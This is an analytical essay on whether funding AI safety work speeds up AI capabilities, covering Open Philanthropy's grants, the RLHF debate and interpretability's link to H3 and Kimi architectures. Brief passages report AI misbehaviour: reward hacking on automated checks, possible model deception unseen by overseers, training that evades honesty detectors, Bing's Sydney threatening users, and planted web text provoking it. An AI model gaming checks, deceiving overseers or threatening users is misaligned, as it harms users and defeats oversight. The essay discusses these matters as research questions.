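In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety research, set aside about $40 million to spend over five months. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites, and said it would set a high bar for three. The detailed criteria in its *TAIS RFP* (2025) include no test for capabilities spillovers in any of the 21, even though Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the NSF programme that had a rule about accuracy.

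Open Philanthropy set a high bar for proposals on more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It wrote that the first two have had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to [their] tractability", and that the new approaches had failed to make clear progress. It also said that it might lack the expertise to recognise good proposals in these areas.

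Open Philanthropy was concerned that safer systems would be too weak or too expensive for anyone to use. Someone worried about spillover might have chosen the same areas for a different reason, since a new kind of model that was both easier to understand and cheaper to train could be a major advance in capabilities. But Open Philanthropy preferred approaches to superintelligence that had some chance of matching current models' efficiency, and it wanted applicants proposing transparent designs to analyse how much harder those designs would make it to reach the most advanced capabilities.

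Open Philanthropy was openly interested in capability gains in one of its favourite areas, the practical use of methods that look inside a model. It wanted better ways to draw out everything a model can do, so that tests don't understate its dangerous abilities. It added that strong versions of these methods could improve a model after training in a way that people understand, for instance by removing "noise" from its parameters.

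Seven of the 21 areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals came under model transparency, and most of those were forms of interpretability, so it was not leaving interpretability unfunded that year. It also invited work on AI agents in several areas. In a separate call, it offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better tests of capabilities.

None of the 21 areas on Open Philanthropy's list was about making RLHF more efficient, although one covered how models learn to exploit raters' mistakes. This omission is consistent with Buck's advice, but Open Philanthropy gave no specific reason for it. It said the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important research, and that it expected to fund some projects outside the list.

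After changing its name, Coefficient Giving gave another explanation for gaps in AI safety as a whole, saying that it and other funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support. A research direction can therefore go unfunded even if no funder has decided against it.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy announced its best-known AI grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and later led the field in capabilities. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, got a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected general support for OpenAI to be beneficial in itself, but that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Above all, Open Philanthropy hoped to influence how OpenAI approached safety and governance.

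Hoffman objected to Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI soon afterwards, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He noted that the grant was Open Philanthropy's largest ever and suspected that OpenAI was mostly not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. If so, he argued, presenting its work as a route to safe superintelligence would draw money and attention away from groups such as MIRI that studied the problem directly.

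Later critics added that the money may have sped up AI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses that year. If Open Philanthropy paid the grant in equal instalments, each would have covered nearly a third of what OpenAI spent in 2017. The speed-up could still have been small if other donors would have replaced the money.

Defenders reply that Open Philanthropy was trying to influence OpenAI, not speed it up. That addresses its motives, but any acceleration was still a downside of seeking influence. The value of that influence is hard to judge. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Critics see this as evidence that a board seat gave little control, while one defender points out that traders on prediction markets had thought the dismissal might last.

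Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky also had close personal ties to OpenAI. He shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Hendrycks would distrust a private estimate made in this kind of situation that the benefits outweigh the spillover, though the ties don't show that Karnofsky's judgement was wrong. Open Philanthropy said it planned an in-depth review after three years, in case it considered renewing the grant. Someone who later searched its website for a published review found none.

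### Redundancy and the equilibrium model

Funders may also decline a project as redundant if it adds little to what companies would do anyway. Keeping results secret can limit spillover, but it doesn't make redundant work more useful.

People often argue both that altruists needn't work on RLHF because companies already do, and that working on it is harmful because it advances capabilities. But the stronger the first objection is, the weaker the second becomes. If a company would have developed the same technique on the same day, the grant changes neither safety nor capabilities. If the grant makes the technique available two months earlier, the safety benefit and the capability gain both come two months earlier. In Christiano's formula, redundancy shrinks the safety and capability terms together, so it can make a good project pointless but can't by itself make it harmful.

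In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy tested proposals for redundancy with companies' own work. Proposals on training models to do more of their reasoning in readable text had to go further than companies already had reason to go. For research on inputs that make models misbehave, Open Philanthropy excluded cases where a model merely gets confused or makes a mistake, because it expected such failures to disappear as companies made their models more capable. NSF's rule on accuracy excludes some of the same work, but for a different reason.

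A simple economic model from 2026 explains when to expect donor funding for safety work to be redundant. In the model, safety work benefits an AI company by protecting its reputation and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation. The company adds to its safety budget until an extra dollar there brings in only as much as an extra dollar spent on capabilities. If a donor pays for commercially useful safety work, the company restores this balance by spending less of its own money on safety.

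Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on safety and $950 million on capabilities (the numbers are invented). A donor gives a nonprofit $5 million to do safety work that the company had planned to do itself. The company then cuts its safety budget to $45 million and moves the other $5 million to capabilities. The world still gets $50 million of safety work, but the company now spends $955 million on capabilities. If the nonprofit publishes its results and five similar companies had each planned the same work, $25 million moves to capabilities.

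In this example the donation speeds up AI even though nothing in the research would make a model smarter. The effect is probably small, because safety budgets are a small part of company spending. A company might also keep the savings, or cut its safety spending by less than $5 million if the nonprofit's work doesn't fully replace its own. The bigger problem for the donor is that the $5 million has bought almost no additional safety.

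If the donor instead chooses work that the company has little commercial reason to do, the company keeps its $50 million safety budget and the world gets $55 million of safety work. There should be plenty of such work, because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people other than the company's customers and shareholders. Under this model, the better choices are therefore ambitious alignment research that might only become useful much later, policy advocacy, and methods for checking that countries keep to an AI treaty.

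The model also assumes that a donor's research replaces the company's own, which isn't always true. If a nonprofit invented a way to catch twice as many dangerous failures for the same money, the company might decide monitoring was now worth buying and spend more on it. People who care about preventing catastrophe may also do the job better than a company that only wants to satisfy regulators, and so notice a deceptive model that a superficial check would miss.

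Until recently, companies had little commercial reason to do work that would also help prevent a catastrophe, so past funders probably made few mistakes by paying for work that companies would have done anyway. That changed in 2026, after a security incident involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies now have stronger reasons to pay for safety, and philanthropists should be warier of projects that an AI company might complete on its own within a few months.

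A related argument is that visible accidents lead companies and governments to demand more safety. Research that prevents small accidents may therefore reduce the pressure for stricter rules, offsetting some of its benefit. On this view, such research can be slightly harmful while AI systems are too weak to take over, but becomes essential once they could. This is a weaker reason to refuse a grant than commercial redundancy, because it relies on accidents being serious enough to change policy but still recoverable, and on governments responding well and in time.

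## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Researchers concerned about powerful AI began developing RLHF in 2017 as a first step towards controlling it. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release set off a rush of investment. People still disagree about how much of that rush came from RLHF, how much from OpenAI's decision to offer a free chatbot, and how much would have happened anyway.

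### How the training works

InstructGPT's training had three stages. Ouyang and colleagues, who wrote the InstructGPT paper, hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgements.

In the first stage, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 requests. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, or imitation learning. Its main limit is that somebody has to write every example, and writing a good answer usually takes longer than recognising one.

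The second stage uses people's ability to recognise good answers. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score, r, so that the answer people preferred in each pair got the higher one. For a single pair, the quantity that training tries to make small is:

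loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives two answers scores of 2 and 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that a person would choose the first answer 73 percent of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. When Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on contractors whose rankings they had left out of training, the models predicted about 70 percent of choices correctly. This is not far below the rate at which contractors agreed with each other, which was only about 73 percent.

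In the third stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is an imperfect substitute for a person, so a language model that pursues its scores too hard will find answers that score well and are bad. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, the one that had learned by imitation:

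reward = r(answer) − β × log(new probability of the answer ÷ starting probability)

OpenAI set β to 0.02. If training makes an answer 1,000 times as likely as before, the penalty is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14. A modest gain in score can therefore outweigh the penalty for a large change in behaviour, though the penalty still limits how large the change can be.

This training made the model worse at several academic language tests. Performance given up to make a system safer or better aligned is called an alignment tax. Making the drift penalty a hundred times larger didn't fix the problem, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text fixed most of it. The final reinforcement learning run for the largest model used less than 2 percent as much computation as training GPT-3, though about 12 times as much as the imitation stage.

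### Why alignment researchers built it

Christiano had been writing about this approach since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to train it to take actions that people rated highly, based on how much they expected to like the consequences. He also expected the simple version to have problems, because people can't judge actions whose consequences they don't understand, and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

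OpenAI's researchers had more elaborate schemes for the first of these problems. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI, and a new AI learns from the result. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. In recursive reward modelling, previously trained AIs help people evaluate the next one. All three need a model that can learn from a limited amount of expensive human judgement, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical.

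Christiano and five co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind tested the idea in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which used people's comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Collecting 5,000 comparisons took around five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano had considered having a program imitate the human judges, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real people would be more convincing.

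Christiano then planned to apply the method to language models by mid-2018 and build a first version of amplification by the end of that year. He later said both timelines were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI to work on debate, led the team that finished the first language-model project in 2019.

In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that the "next thing" RLHF was supposed to lead to more or less never came. He knows of two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on overseeing AI, neither of which got very far. Christiano explains that he had expected debate and similar schemes to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He considers this the best argument against the value of his early work, because if the follow-up research needed much larger models, alignment researchers could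 have let somebody else develop RLHF and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI next used RLHF to train models to summarise text, and then to follow instructions in general. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT as OpenAI's first application of its alignment research to its product. OpenAI suggested that the training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that prompts alone could not easily bring out.

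In a parallel project, *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) taught GPT-3 to use the web. They had people answer questions with a text-based browser, trained the model to imitate them, and then used a reward model to pick the best of several answers. People preferred the model's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69 percent of the time. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, remembers John Schulman, who worked on the project, arguing that it was alignment research because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined him. Someone from the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and Ngo's understanding is that it reused much of WebGPT's code.

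Irving had meanwhile moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had expected the approach to fail because it was too easy. He said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Ngo thinks Sparrow was important for Gemini, DeepMind's later family of models.

Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, whose first paper described training a general assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. A second paper applied RLHF to the same goal. Anthropic described this as tackling alignment directly. Ngo objects that Anthropic had no such assistant to align until it built one, and that this assistant was the predecessor of its product, Claude.

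### Christiano's defence

In early 2023, as ChatGPT spread quickly, Christiano defended the RLHF work he did from 2017 to 2020. He argued first that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but thought companies would by then have strong reasons to develop it themselves.

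Christiano also thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly for other reasons. It was a conversational assistant that ordinary people could easily try, whereas OpenAI had offered earlier models mainly to developers. Its underlying model was better than GPT-3, and the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Christiano expected people to notice soon in any case, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

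In his view, the benefits came from putting a basic solution into practice. Before anyone had built RLHF, researchers could only speculate about how it would fail, and machine learning researchers had little reason to care about fixing the failures. Once it existed, people could deliberately give a model a weak or easily misled judge and study how the model behaved. He also thought the objection had a strange implication for the field, since alignment researchers who avoid every problem whose solution would make AI more useful may end up doing no engineering, and then be unable to put their own ideas into practice when they are needed.

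Christiano thought avoiding RLHF would also leave an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. He compared slowing AI by keeping it unhelpful to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones.

He wrote that each RLHF research project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He later guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days and put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, though not the top 10.

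### Habryka's reply

Oliver Habryka answered that RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of that to RLHF. After an analyst's report estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

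"Nearly the only difference" is too strong, since the underlying model had also improved between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But Habryka had another argument that doesn't depend on that claim. For two years he had been telling people that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembers it, they replied that if there were so much money in RLHF, companies focused on capabilities would already be working on it. ChatGPT's success is good evidence against that reply, but weaker evidence about what companies would have done next, because a company can overlook an opportunity and still find it a year later.

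Habryka pointed out that well over a year (in fact about two and a half) had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any capabilities-focused lab building its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people. Sparrow isn't much evidence for Christiano's side either, since its leader had run OpenAI's RLHF team. Christiano replied that Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models after GPT-3's success and would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialisation.

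Some evidence from outside these circles favours Christiano. Ouyang and colleagues list earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward in translation, dialogue and story writing, and *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* cites older research on learning from preferences. Alignment researchers were therefore not the only people who would have thought of learning from human judgements. They were the first to make it work on a large, general language model, but it is unclear from the record how long others would have taken.

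### Whether imitation works nearly as well

Ngo considers Christiano's arguments suspect and thinks the InstructGPT results contradict Christiano's claim about imitation. He quotes OpenAI's finding that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and adds in brackets that this GPT-3 had been through supervised fine-tuning. If he were right about the fine-tuning, RLHF would have beaten imitation with a model less than a hundredth of the size, and Christiano's claim would be very hard to defend.

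But the large model in that comparison was plain GPT-3, which had never trained on the contractors' answers. Ouyang and colleagues explain that, apart from size, InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 only in having trained on human data, and that the result holds even when GPT-3 gets a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. It is easy to mistake the large model for the 175-billion-parameter *supervised* model, because their chart shows how often people preferred each model's answers to the supervised model's. On its own, the famous result leaves open the possibility that imitation produced most of the improvement.

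Other results in the paper mostly count against Christiano's claim. At 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers to the supervised model's about 73 percent of the time and to plain GPT-3's 85 percent of the time.

The formula for the reward model's loss can be used to compare these two figures roughly, since it treats each preference rate as a difference in score. A rate of 85 percent corresponds to a difference of about 1.7 points, and 73 percent to about 1.0. By this measure, reinforcement learning supplied a little under 60 percent of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3, and imitation supplied the rest. Real preferences may not add up this neatly, but a method that wins nearly three comparisons in four is noticeably better than "nearly as well" suggests.

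InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on the preferences of the same contractors who judged it. Beth Barnes, an AI evaluation researcher, raised this objection with Ngo. Ouyang and colleagues partly answer it with a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. But this group came from the same agencies, and a person rating a single answer may not value the same things as a paying customer.

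InstructGPT also did better on TruthfulQA, a test that doesn't use the contractors' preferences and consists of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. With the standard prompt, the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25 percent of the time, the supervised model 27 percent and InstructGPT 69 percent. The gap was smaller with other prompts. When the prompt also included an instruction to answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the supervised model scored 21 percent and InstructGPT 32 percent.

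RLHF did much less for general ability. Without worked examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, a test that requires counting and arithmetic with facts from a passage, while the supervised model scored 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, InstructGPT scored slightly higher than both. These results fit OpenAI's description of the training as unlocking abilities the model already had. If RLHF brought powerful AI closer in those years, it probably did so by making models more useful and attracting money, and hardly at all by making them more intelligent.

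### Products trained without reinforcement learning

However, OpenAI did not use reinforcement learning to train all the models it sold. It disclosed in a footnote to its announcement that the InstructGPT models on its API had used the same human feedback data but a slightly different training method. According to OpenAI's documentation, a later API model, text-davinci-002, learned by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. Its successor, text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons of the two and thought the improvement was real but modest.

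This supports him on reinforcement learning in particular. Nakano and colleagues also got their best results without reinforcement learning, by selecting answers with a reward model. But both alternatives still depend on people judging a model's outputs, which was the central idea of the 2017 research. OpenAI might well have built something close to ChatGPT using human ratings without reinforcement learning, but that does little to show that alignment researchers' work on human feedback was unimportant.

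RLHF's advantage over imitation could also be larger in a product than in a typical comparison. One participant in the debate guessed that RLHF is only a little better than imitation at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries a great deal about bad answers. Habryka similarly thought that the main problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying offensive or controversial things, and that doing this with example conversations alone would have been painful.

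InstructGPT is a poor example of RLHF making a chatbot safe to release. When Ouyang and colleagues told the largest models to be as offensive as possible, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3 and 0.26 for the supervised model. OpenAI had asked the contractors who produced the training data to put helpfulness first, and the model became more helpful even to people who wanted abusive text. RLHF strengthens whatever the raters reward, so it can make a chatbot safe to release only if they reward refusing harmful requests.

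Habryka and Ngo also point to Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which insulted and threatened some of its users. Habryka took Sydney as an example of what the next best method after RLHF produces, and called it economically unviable. But the claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF came from a guess by Gwern. Another participant noted that Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not, which suggests that Microsoft had done its supervised training badly. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to provoke it. With so many differences between Sydney and ChatGPT, the comparison is weak evidence about RLHF.

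### The method and the public release

Habryka's $10 billion figure is for ChatGPT as a whole. To work out the effect of RLHF research from it, one has to estimate how much the money sped up AI, what share of ChatGPT's impact came from RLHF, and how much later RLHF would have arrived without the people who developed it.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the first of these than their opening statements suggested. Christiano had called $10 billion unreasonable, but Habryka was counting all spending on AI, including inside companies such as Google, and guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had added 2 to 5 percent to a total that large. He estimated that without the release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards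 building human-level AI and thought a race between Microsoft and Google would do further damage. Another participant thought the investment figures were far too high and that the largest technology companies would spend nearer $50 billion between them, which would make $10 billion a much bigger share.

Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, and half of his estimate is four to eight weeks. In the earlier break-even example, which used invented numbers, each lost day removed 2.74 researcher-years of safety work. At that rate, four to eight weeks would remove roughly 75 to 155 researcher-years. Christiano thinks his own work led to a loss of about three days, which would remove about 8. Making up the larger loss would be a lot for one line of research, but it is not impossible for RLHF, since so much later alignment work has used it.

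These figures are still based on the assumption that RLHF would never have been developed without the early research. If another company would have developed it a year later, both the harm and the benefit to safety are smaller.

OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT was also separate from the research. Anthropic had trained an assistant with RLHF and held it back until after ChatGPT came out, which Ngo counts in its favour. Having the method therefore did not require a company to launch a free public chatbot. Christiano defended the research but said it was reasonable to think the release had been a very destructive decision. Someone deciding whether to fund RLHF in 2018 could have influenced when the method became available, but would have had little say over how OpenAI used it four years later. A careful funder would still have counted the chance of such a release against the research, especially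 when the researchers worked for the company that would make the decision.

Ngo gives estimates like these less weight because he doubts that anyone can make them reliably. He is more troubled that the research so closely matched what a far-sighted person trying to advance capabilities would have done. Christiano's theoretical case for amplification relied heavily on the safety of imitating people, but the papers added RLHF because it performed better. Some researchers also argued that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than reinforcement learning, but alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then applied reinforcement learning to language models. Ngo takes this as a sign that the safety argument was often insincere.

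Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing advanced AI, replied that starting with RLHF was good science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have told whether the debate helped or the model had merely benefited from human ratings. This is a sound reason to build RLHF before the more ambitious schemes, but a weaker reason to make it ready for a product, which is where much of the commercial effect came from.

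### Human feedback in 2026

Human comparisons play a smaller part in training now than they did for ChatGPT. Companies do much of their reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, for example by testing whether code passes its tests. These tasks don't need a reward model to predict human judgments, but the model being trained may learn to pass the check without doing the task. Marks mentions making such tasks harder to exploit as one of the ordinary ways safety researchers can improve commercial models.

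AI models now make many of the judgements that contractors used to make about answers no program can check. Anthropic was early to replace some human comparisons with the judgements of a model that followed written principles. According to *What just happened?*, it later used AI to write tests for its models and to search the models for faults. Ngo thinks Anthropic now relies on AI help so widely that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

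A grant to make human comparisons cheaper would therefore probably change little in 2026, for safety or for capabilities, because companies already have strong reasons to do that work and have other sources of feedback. The dispute now concerns tasks that are hard for anyone to grade. Marks's example is investigating an incident and writing a report that gives the reader an accurate picture of it. In 2023, the follow-up work that most excited Christiano included training AI to give correct answers when people can't easily judge them. Ngo suspects that this is the next big bottleneck for capabilities, and expects most research on it to be good enough to produce training data for current models but not to oversee much stronger ones.

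## Interpretability and the design of better models

RLHF changed models directly, and companies could sell the result. Interpretability research usually produces knowledge about a network without changing it, so its spillover depends on somebody else using that knowledge. The standard example in this debate is Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, a 2022 language-model design. Its inventors, most of them at Stanford, drew on a discovery by safety researchers at Anthropic.

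### How an explanation can improve a network

The most obvious use for an explanation of a model's behavior is finding faults. An engineer who knows why a model gets certain questions wrong can fix the cause, rather than adding training data and hoping it helps. A good debugging tool would work on almost any fault, whether the model is deceiving its users or failing at arithmetic.

Researchers can also use an explanation to design a new architecture, the basic design of a network before training. If they know which internal mechanism gives a model a useful ability, they can look for a more efficient way to build that mechanism in, as the inventors of the H3 architecture did.

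Interpretability research might also make training cheaper. Some small networks first memorise their training examples and only much later learn the general rule, a process known as grokking. Nanda worked out in detail how one such network had learned a form of addition. Another alignment researcher saw some chance that others would build on this analysis to make networks learn general rules sooner, but still thought the work helped alignment much more than capabilities. Nanda thought the work was too far from the most advanced models to worry about.

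Researchers could also use the output of interpretability tools to train a model. For example, if a tool detects when a model presents a statement as true while internally representing it as false, training that penalises this could make the model more honest, and so a better product. But the training would reward any change that stops the tool from detecting a falsehood, even if the model still produces it. Nanda expected that combining interpretability with RLHF would easily improve both capabilities and alignment. He wanted people to try it, partly to learn whether it breaks the interpretability tools and makes a model's failures harder to see.

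### Induction heads

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and most later language models, contains many attention heads, each of which selects certain earlier tokens and copies information from them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text.

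If a text reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next. Two heads in different layers of the network work together to do this:

1. The first head gives each token a record of the token before it, so "sat" now carries the information that it followed "cat".
2. The second head looks for a token whose record matches the current one, "cat". It finds "sat" and raises the probability of that word.

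The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified induction heads by running models on repeated random sequences, where memorised facts about language do not help.

Researchers suspected that induction heads produce most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. This ability lets a model pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. Across 34 Transformers, it improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers altered the architecture to change when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of it was only correlational.

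Later experiments support the idea in somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes disabling every induction head in three models as they predicted invented token sequences. Performance fell to chance in the models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and became much worse in the one with 3 billion. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

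Olsson and colleagues presented their work as a step towards safety. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help people fix current problems and anticipate new ones, and they noted that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour harder to predict after a long text. But in-context learning, which they were explaining, is also one of the most useful things a language model does.

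### Designing H3 around recall

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size and updating it with each token. They had done well on audio and other continuous signals but lagged behind Transformers on language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why.

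They tested small models on two artificial tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. In the induction task, a special marker appears twice in a sequence of 30 tokens, and the model has to recall which token followed it the first time. In the associative recall task, the model reads a list of pairs, then the first item of one pair, and has to recall the second. After "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, the answer is "2".

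Existing state space models did badly on these tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that they lacked two abilities: remembering the token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens from different parts of a text. They designed H3 to supply both. In simplified form, an H3 layer computes:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input that the network learns to compute. The short memory holds the last few tokens, and the long memory can hold something for the rest of the text. In the example above, when the model reads "2", its short memory contains "a". The inner multiplication lets "2" into the long memory because it came after "a". When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication lets the stored "2" out. H3 therefore stores the answer in advance, whereas a pair of attention heads finds it by searching back through the whole text.

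### What the design achieved

Fu and colleagues then trained larger versions, with about 125 million parameters, on web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. They also tried hybrids that kept two ordinary attention layers.

| Architecture | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
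|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Without attention layers, H3 came within 0.4 points of the Transformer, compared with 3.4 for Gated State Spaces. The tasks had therefore exposed a real weakness, but they were only a rough guide to how well a model predicts ordinary text, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both tasks and better on ordinary text.

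Only the hybrids beat the Transformer, and the new design mattered much less in them. The H3 hybrid was 1.0 point better than the Transformer, and the Gated State Spaces hybrid was 0.8 points better, even though Gated State Spaces had scored close to chance on the induction task. The two attention layers can probably do the recall themselves, which leaves little for H3's special memory to add.

Without worked examples, the largest H3 hybrid, with 2.7 billion parameters, averaged 56.8 percent on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. OPT, a Transformer of the same size, averaged 55.5 percent. H3 was 15 points ahead on one test and about as far behind on another. A smaller hybrid, with 1.3 billion parameters, generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a comparable Transformer. That speed comes from the fixed-size summary, which state space models had before anyone knew about induction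 heads.

### From H3 to Kimi

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) introduced a successor to H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They explicitly based their tests on mechanistic interpretability and made them harder, for instance by enlarging the vocabulary. A Hyena model with 335 million parameters matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20 percent less training computation.

A saving like that would matter a great deal if it held for the largest models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power available for training doubles every year. Needing 20 percent less makes the same chips go 1.25 times as far, which equals about four months of growth. If every company adopted the method and interpretability deserved 1 percent of the credit, its share would be a little over a day. In the earlier break-even example, a project worth 5 researcher-years of safety progress stopped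 being worth funding at 1.8 days.

The early results did not hold up that well. For *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 models and compared the newer designs with a strong modern Transformer. At about 360 million parameters, H3 had a perplexity of 10.4, worse than the Transformer's 9.4. On average, 82 percent of the gap between the newer designs and attention came from the newer designs' weaker recall of associations seen earlier in the text. A Transformer with 70 million parameters was better at this kind of recall than a Hyena model 20 times its size.

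These designs had earned perfect scores on tests of recall but were failing at it in real text. The earlier tests had included only one question per text, always in the same place, and used very few different tokens. Real text often requires several recalls over varying distances. Arora and colleagues built a harder test with these features, and *Memory by Design* (2026) still uses it to compare new architectures. The researchers had found the problem by sorting a model's errors on ordinary text, without analyzing its internal mechanisms.

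In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) merged H3's design with a standard part of the Transformer and let each token influence what the model stores or forgets. They used two artificial tasks, one of them the induction task, to explain why this was needed. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched Transformers twice its size.

In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), Magdalena Wache judged that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten timelines much, because this type of architecture seemed unlikely to become the state of the art. Her prediction about the architecture now looks wrong. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of attention that needs less compute. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version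 of the earlier Kimi Linear, and as by far the largest model with public weights at the time.

A thin line of descent runs from H3 to K3. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traces Kimi's method to a technique called the gated delta rule. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) cites a paper on gated delta networks whose subtitle presents them as an improvement to Mamba's second version. Mamba took part of its design from H3.

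Most of what K3 inherited came from other sources. State space models existed before H3, as did linear attention, which approximates ordinary attention, and Arora and colleagues trace associative recall tests back to at least 2014. Raschka explains many of K3's design choices as ways to make the model cheaper to run, which companies want regardless of what safety researchers do. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), frontier models that use linear attention combine it with some form of ordinary attention. In Fu and colleagues' hybrids, combining H3 with ordinary attention made H3's contribution small.

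Work on induction heads gave these researchers good reason to believe that recall was what state space models were missing, and may have saved them some time finding the problem. The case study's main conclusion, that timelines were probably little affected, still looks right, but for a different reason. Although the architecture succeeded, interpretability contributed only a small part of it.

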